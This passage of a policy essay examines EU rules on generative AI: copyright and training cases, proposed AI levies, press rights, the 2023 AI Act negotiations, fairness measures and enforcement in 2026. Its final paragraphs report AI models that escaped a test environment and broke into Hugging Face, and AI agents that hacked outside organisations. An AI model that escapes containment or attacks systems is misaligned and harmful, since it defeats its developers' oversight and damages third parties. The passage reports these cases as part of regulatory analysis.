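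Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains why the mining exception did not protect Suno. A copy of a song that stays in the finished model serves no further analysis, so Suno did not make that copy for mining. Suno also lacked lawful access to the recordings because it had bypassed a technical barrier to obtain them.

This was the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can lead to liability in Germany. The illustrator could not use it on her own. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, only collecting societies can bring a claim in Germany over acts committed in the United States. She would have to persuade her society to sue, and it would probably need evidence like GEMA's that the model had memorised works. A picture that merely resembles her style would not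 be enough, because copyright does not protect style.

Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the Court of Justice of the European Union, takes a view more favourable to developers. He thinks the mining exception generally covers the training of language models, according to the court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His opinion of 3 November 2026, which advises the judges before they rule, concerns *Like Company*, the court's first case on generative AI, in which a Hungarian operator of news sites is suing Google over its chatbot Gemini.

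Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, gives this view only for completeness. He considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Gemini had trained on the Hungarian articles, and he describes some of his answers as provisional. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, points out that the opinion is not binding but that the court often follows such advice. Cornelißen adds that Szpunar would not let developers draw on obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Lawful access therefore matters in Szpunar's analysis, as it did in Munich, and a ruling along his lines would not necessarily rescue Suno. But it would leave the opt-out as the illustrator's main legal means of keeping her pictures out of training.

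Biga (2026) defends the opt-out against a requirement of prior consent in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for. He argues that needing a licence for every item would be a major barrier for the AI sector, and that countries with strict rules would lose the chance to build models suited to their own language and culture. He acknowledges that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners. He also wants rights reservations to be standardised and machine-readable, which would have prevented one of the problems Kneschke faced.

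Biga replies to authors that copyright still applies to what a model produces. This is true but does little for illustrators, who can lose a commission to a generated book cover that copies none of their pictures. A rule requiring artists' consent to training would also do little for them, unless so many refused that developers could not build a good model without their work.

### Levies and public AI

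The Brussels centre itself doubts that copyright is enough. In FES Future of Work and Open Future's *Sustaining original content in the age of generative AI* (2025), the concept note for the second event, the organisers say they are "not convinced" that stronger copyright and the EU's existing digital laws could solve the problem. They argue that copyright has so far not changed the business practices of model providers. The unsigned note is probably the closest the centre comes to a position on creative work.

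Teresa Nobre had made a similar point in 2024, when she said that copyright may not be the only tool available. She is legal director of COMMUNIA, an association that works on copyright and whose president is Keller. Agius Saliba agreed with her about copyright. Nobre and the two MEPs on her panel also agreed that Europe should not stop the development of generative AI.

*Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025), a white paper for Open Future, proposes an AI levy, a compulsory payment by AI companies that goes to the people and institutions that produce information. Josef Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, spoke at neither event but has designed a different levy that deals with several gaps in the debate. The Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI* summarises his proposal.

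| | Keller's levy | Drexl's levy |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies with commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information | Commercial providers and operators of generative AI |
| Who receives the money | Creators and rightholders, public service media, cultural heritage institutions, open content platforms, public AI projects | Authors |
| What earns a share | Producing, preserving or sharing knowledge | Payments from a collecting society over the past five years, to which the levy adds a surcharge |

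Drexl points out that copyright law forbids imitating a work but has always allowed a new work to replace an older one. An AI-written article can therefore displace a journalist without containing a single sentence from existing texts. Drexl thinks GEMA's victory over OpenAI obscures this underlying problem, because models memorise relatively few works and developers have strong reasons to prevent memorisation.

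His levy suits the illustrator best of all the proposals. AI companies would pay it, and she would not have to prove anything about training data or have an employer or a union. But she would need a collecting society and a record of payments from it, so a graduate who never got her first commissions, perhaps because of AI, would receive almost nothing. Keller's levy would not require the illustrator to prove anything either, but she would share the proceeds with broadcasters, museums and the builders of public AI.

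Drexl argues that authors whose work no model ever used should also be paid, because they face the same competition from AI output as everyone else. He also expects developers to accept the levy, because good models depend on human work and deteriorate when they train too heavily on AI-generated material. This prediction is less convincing, because all developers need new human work but each would prefer the others to pay for it, which is a good argument for making the levy compulsory.

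The levy also leaves out much of what Young and Stutzman asked for. An illustrator who never wanted her pictures in a model would be paid but could not keep them out. Keller accepts this shift away from consent. In Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons*, he argues for collecting money when companies deploy AI services instead of licensing the training, and he objects that copyright sends revenue to "a narrow class of professional creators and commercial rightholders". He admits that the scope of the levy needs more modelling and experimentation. Lawmakers could combine a levy with an enforceable opt-out, although companies would then argue that they were paying twice.

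A second opinion by Szpunar, of 19 November 2026, bears on whether EU law would allow Drexl's design. It concerns a Belgian law that gives authors and performers a right to payment from streaming and content-sharing platforms, even after they have assigned their other rights to a producer. They cannot waive or transfer this right, and collecting societies exercise it for them. Szpunar finds the mechanism compatible with EU law in principle, but he objects to some of the detailed rules and says authors must remain free to allow use without payment, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026).

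This is encouraging for Drexl, whose right would also be non-transferable and go through collecting societies. But the Belgian platforms pay for works they actually use. The opinion leaves open the harder question of whether a state may charge a company for competing with authors in general.

Keller wants part of the levy to fund public AI, meaning models and infrastructure that serve the public interest. The 2025 panel was divided on this. Ioan Kaes of AEPO-ARTIS, which represents performers' organisations, doubted that much of a recently announced 50 billion euro investment would go to public AI rather than to partnerships with private companies. Giuseppe Abbamonte, director for media policy at the European Commission, thought public models should specialise in areas such as Europe's many languages, law and science rather than compete with the large general models. Stefan Kaufmann of Wikimedia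 Deutschland warned that generative models produce plausible statements but cannot reliably provide true and justified knowledge, a problem that public ownership would not fix.

Geese called in 2024 for less dependence on a few American companies, and public AI would reduce that dependence. It would do little for the illustrator, since a public image generator would compete with her just as a private one does.

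### Journalism

Chatbots can also use news publishers' articles after training has ended. Gemini, for example, retrieves current web pages when it answers a question, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Publishers fear that readers who get a summary this way will not visit their sites, and that they will lose income as a result. Renate Schroeder, director of the European Federation of Journalists, told the 2025 event that 80 per cent of advertising money already goes to the big platforms. She called journalism a public good and said that the public would lose out.

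On this point Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company* is more favourable to publishers. EU law gives them a right over the online use of their publications, which protects the wording but not the facts. He thinks a chatbot may infringe this right if an answer recognisably reuses an article's form of expression, so much that the reader no longer needs the original. It also matters whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall. The provider is liable if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent such use.

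A chatbot that only restates the facts would remain legal, even though the publisher may lose just as many readers to it. A right is worth little to a publisher that cannot negotiate a price for it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found. In the Belgian case, Szpunar would let a state supervise negotiations and require platforms to hand over the information needed to set a price. Both sides must still be free to refuse a deal, a freedom that is worth more to Google than to a small news site.

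Drexl would fund journalism separately, through a citizens' levy similar to the German broadcasting fee. Voters would decide every year which press publishers receive the money. They might well choose outlets that share their views over those that do investigative work, so the outcome would depend heavily on Drexl's quality standards and on who enforces them. Publishers would also have to spend a minimum share of their costs on journalists' pay, which would discourage them from replacing staff with generative AI. The illustrator would benefit only if the rules counted her magazine fees towards that minimum.

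## Rules for the makers of large models

The AI Act puts several duties on the companies that train large models, including duties on copyright. Some contributors to the foundation's platforms want these duties to be strict, others would rather regulate particular uses, and the Brussels centre thinks Europe also needs its own programme for the technology. A similar argument, with social democrats on both sides, nearly stopped the Act from passing in late 2023.

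### The dispute of 2023

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed to class as high-risk any AI that could write complex texts without human oversight. They were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, objected that many harmless activities would then count as high-risk. Members reported 67 meetings on AI that month, the peak of that year's lobbying, according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence.

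Parliament adopted a milder version in June. Foundation models would not be high-risk by default, but their makers would have to account for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Makers of generative models would also have to disclose that a machine had produced the output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. In October, Tudorache told Fleming-Jones in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues* that he could not see "any scenario in which it disappears". He thought the open question was which models to cover.

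Parliament and Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, proposed stricter duties for "high-impact" models. Testers would try to break a model's safeguards before release, and outside auditors would examine the model and its data afterwards. On 10 November, Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter rules for foundation models and the talks broke down, according to Jascha Bareis's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it.

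Chancellor Olaf Scholz's Social Democrats (SPD), the party closest to the FES, led the German government that opposed what Benifei was negotiating for Parliament. Spain's socialist government was on Benifei's side, and he later said on the foundation's Barcelona panel that Parliament had been "lucky" to have it as a counterpart. The three-country paper is only weak evidence of what the SPD wanted, because Scholz governed with Greens and liberals, whose ministers ran the ministries in charge of the Act. Robert Habeck, the Green economics minister, argued that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. No FES text on the dispute from those months has turned up, in *International Politics and Society* or elsewhere, so it is unclear which side the foundation's authors took.

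The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). On 8 December the negotiators agreed on two levels of duties:

| Models | Main duties |
|---|---|
| All general-purpose models, with exceptions for open-source ones | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content |
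| Models with systemic risk | All of the above, plus testing, risk assessment and reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

*Regulierung generativer KI* (2023), EDV Gerichtstag's slides on the deal, defines a systemic risk as a significant effect on the EU's internal market that comes from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In practice, computing power is the main test. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

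The three governments got part of what they wanted, because companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. But the duties behind the code are law, and the Commission can fine companies that ignore them.

### Binding duties and the problem of stereotypes

Benifei has defended these duties ever since. In *Supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI*, he argues that people still claim the Act obstructs innovation because that story is easier to tell. People look at the two or three companies that did very well without regulation, he says, and are less drawn to the accidents, some fatal, and the violations of users' rights that occurred in the same environment.

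He has also complained about pressure from business organisations, and the figures on access support his complaint. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles. This access did not necessarily bring influence. Parliament dropped the high-risk label after the March meetings, but Voss's objection to it was reasonable on the merits. Google asked the negotiators to reject a separate tier for advanced models, but they kept one.

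At the Barcelona panel, recorded by Global Progressive Mobilisation, Benifei singled out the transparency rules for generative AI for protection while the EU revised the Act. He was worried about malicious uses that harm workers and about the mass spread of unlabelled deepfakes. He said talks on this at the UN and the G7 were struggling, mainly because of American resistance.

Detailed guidance can also strip a binding duty of much of its content. Eunews reported on a letter from negotiators of the Act protesting against a draft of the code of practice. They insisted that risks to fundamental rights and democracy are systemic risks, which the most powerful providers must assess and reduce. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow this duty through a code after the vote. Benifei separately criticised the draft's provisions on copyright and transparency.

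The letter matters for discrimination, the harm from generative AI that the foundation's authors discuss most. Katharina Mosene, a researcher at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, wrote an essay for the FES called *Wie generative KI Diskriminierung verstärkt* ("How generative AI reinforces discrimination"). Mosene (2025) argues that chatbots and image generators often spread racist, sexist and classist stereotypes because their training data is distorted. GesellschaftsReport BW (2025), an official report from Baden-Württemberg, cites related work of hers on how users entrench these prejudices further by sharing what the models produce.

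In *A leader's responsibility to harness AI*, on the Brussels centre's site, Gengler reports that six image generators received the prompt "Show me powerful people", and about nine in ten of the people in the pictures were men, mostly white and older. The centre takes a similar view in its own name. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and Gender Equality* says that technology is "never value-free" and that training data can carry historical discrimination into a model.

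This is a good argument for duties on whoever trains the model. An advertising agency that uses an image generator can reject a picture, but it cannot inspect or change the training data. The same slant reaches every other customer of the model. But the Act's lower tier requires documentation, not fairness, so a maker has to deal with stereotypes only if its model is in the upper tier and they count as a systemic risk. If a code let providers leave out fundamental rights, the duties would do little about the problem Mosene describes.

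### The Managerkreis and rules for particular uses

Two of the three Managerkreis essays that the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung published in February 2024 would put less emphasis on rules for the makers of large models. In one, the Berlin lawyer Jan Mönikes welcomes the AI Act as an important step and wants clear rules on liability, fundamental rights and transparency. But he warns that excessive demands for transparency, compliance and explainability in foundation models could be counterproductive. He rejects a "one-size-fits-all" approach like the EU's data protection law and prefers rules that depend on the risk of each application.

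His reason is partly cultural. Good results need good training data, and he thinks copyright, data protection, personality rights and the protection of minors now get in the way. Unless lawmakers resolve these conflicts, he expects other languages, legal systems and cultures to shape AI one-sidedly. Mosene also starts from skewed training data, but she is concerned with prejudice in the material, while Mönikes is concerned with European material that developers may not use. Both problems can exist at once, since more German text in a training set would also bring in German stereotypes.

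Mönikes does not oppose strict rules in general, but he thinks the debate about limits should start with software that predicts crimes or court decisions, because money can compensate for a copyright infringement but not for lost civil rights. He adds that data protection and consumer law can protect citizens from companies but not from an overreaching state. Few of the foundation's other texts on AI make this point, perhaps because unions and authors mostly deal with employers and technology firms.

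Lukas von Kohout, the Telekom manager, calls the Act a good starting point. He likes that it came early, focuses on use cases and allows authorities to examine individual cases. He wants sharper definitions and an efficient way of examining cases, worked out with business. He then wants the EU to harmonise its approach with the United States and Asia, at least enough that everyone uses the same terms in the same way. The request is modest, and Telekom has an obvious interest in it because it is building a language model with Asian partners.

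His praise fits the Commission's 2021 draft better than the law he was writing about. By February 2024 the negotiators had added duties that apply to a model however customers use it. Microsoft had argued against this in a meeting with the Commission in March 2023, asking for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Google compared duties on advanced models to checking how a car is built instead of doing crash tests. This comparison helps Google's case less than it seems to, because carmakers have to arrange the crash tests themselves before the car reaches the customer.

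### Why fairness depends on the use

The best reason for looking at uses is Nathalie Sellmeijer's point, in the same paper, that a model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Researchers have several measures of fairness, each with some justification.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. The employer wants software to choose whom to invite.

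| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Program 1: invitations | 60 | 30 |
| Program 2: invitations | 45 | 45 |
| Program 2: qualified applicants invited | 45 | 30 |

Program 1 invites all the qualified applicants and no one else. It is fair in the sense that qualified men and women have the same chance of being invited, but it fails a test that compares invitation rates, because it invites 60 per cent of the men and only 30 per cent of the women. Program 2 passes that test by inviting 45 per cent of each group. To do so, it rejects 15 qualified men and invites 15 unqualified women, so a qualified man has a 75 per cent chance and a qualified woman a 100 per cent chance. A program could pass both tests only by inviting unqualified women. For example, it could invite all 90 qualified applicants and 30 unqualified women, which makes 60 per cent of each group. It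 would then fail a third test, which requires unqualified men and women to have the same chance, because it would invite none of the 40 unqualified men.

The figures for "qualified" may themselves be unfair. If the employer derived them from past promotions, and past managers preferred men, Program 1 reproduces that preference. Sellmeijer calls this historical bias. She also describes representational bias, which arises when minorities are missing from the data, and two kinds of bias that depend on how a model is used. It may be used in the wrong setting, or it may have to serve so many purposes that it suits none of them properly.

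A general-purpose model is an extreme case of that last problem, because its maker cannot choose one measure that is right for hiring, lending and school software. Even for Gengler's image generators the standard is unclear, since a picture of nine men and one woman might be accurate for some boardrooms and still repeat a stereotype. But Sellmeijer's first rule is to examine the training data, and only the maker can do that thoroughly. She also observes that people question a model less when they have bought it from a supplier. Her advice therefore supports holding the maker responsible for the data and the company that uses the model responsible for choosing a measure. She herself concludes only that there is no ready-made solution and that regulation should allow for the great variety of uses.

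### European models and European firms

FES Future of Work, the Brussels centre, objects mainly to who decides where the technology goes. In the unsigned commentary that calls the EU's digital laws vital but "defensive", it objects that AI is driven by private corporations, a preference for markets and an "almost religious belief in technological solutions". It sees rents and control over data passing to fewer and fewer firms. Rules for large models can make these firms more careful, but they do not create new firms to compete with them.

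A policy study for the centre takes up that task. According to the centre's summary, it calls for investment through a European Digital Industrial Policy, which would drive innovation and reduce dependence on foreign technology companies, alongside enforcement of the EU's existing digital laws. The three governments of November 2023 also wanted European models, but they tried to get them by keeping the rules light.

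The main factual disagreement is therefore whether duties hold European companies back. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to the start-up Mistral, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate from the autumn of 2023 that about ten providers would fall into the strictest category then under discussion, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Mistral had 18 employees at the time. American companies built their lead well before the first duties on models applied in August 2025, so the duties cannot have caused it. They could still make it harder to catch up, since a European company that trained a large enough model would also have to meet the stricter duties.

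Most European companies will never train such a model. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, expected "European applications built on top of American foundation models". If he is right, light rules for model makers are bad for European business. Bareis pointed out that the three-country proposal would have shifted the costs of compliance and liability to the thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that adapt the models. A small German software company cannot test an American model as well as its maker can, and can hardly test it at all without documentation.

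The European alternatives were less independent than the governments' case suggested. Former Google head Eric Schmidt was a major investor in Mistral, and Germany's Aleph Alpha relied on Oracle for cloud infrastructure and on Nvidia for hardware. In Barcelona, the Spanish socialist Emma López said that data centres should come with supercomputers and AI factories, so that Spain contributes talent as well as energy. The moderator asked how growth could create wealth in Europe if it came from firms based elsewhere. Maha Abdel Nasser, the Egyptian member of parliament, said her country was discussing its own AI act but had no leverage over the companies. The EU has some leverage even without a European champion, because the companies do not want to lose its market.

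### The revised Act and its first test

The Commission has been able to enforce the model duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for makers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

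The "digital omnibus" on AI came into force on 27 July, a few days before these powers began. This law revises the Act and postpones the rules for high-risk systems, including those for hiring, to dates in 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national supervision, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The omnibus does not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

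Duties on the models are enforceable, but most of the rules for risky uses are not yet, which is almost the reverse of what Mönikes and von Kohout preferred. The distinction between models and uses also matters less now for a company like OpenAI, which makes both a model and the chatbot that runs on it. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for such systems, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

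Makers of AI models may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Previously the Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Without such data a developer often cannot tell whether a model treats groups differently, so the change should make Sellmeijer's tests easier to carry out, though it does not settle which measure to use.

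The omnibus also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if it intends its system for this purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable precautions. A user breaks the law only if they use a system in order to make such material.

The remaining news comes from 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI oversight enters the phase of real enforcement"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The transparency rules that Benifei wanted to protect have applied since August, although providers of older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a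 platform where developers share AI models. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post" and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A law that dealt only with uses would be hard to apply to these cases, because no customer had asked for the break-ins. The cases therefore strengthen Benifei's side of the argument considerably. But they suggest a gap in the duties he negotiated, since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Microsoft had lobbied in 2023 for an exemption for models not on the market. The Commission now has to decide whether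 the Act covers a model that escapes while its maker is still testing it.
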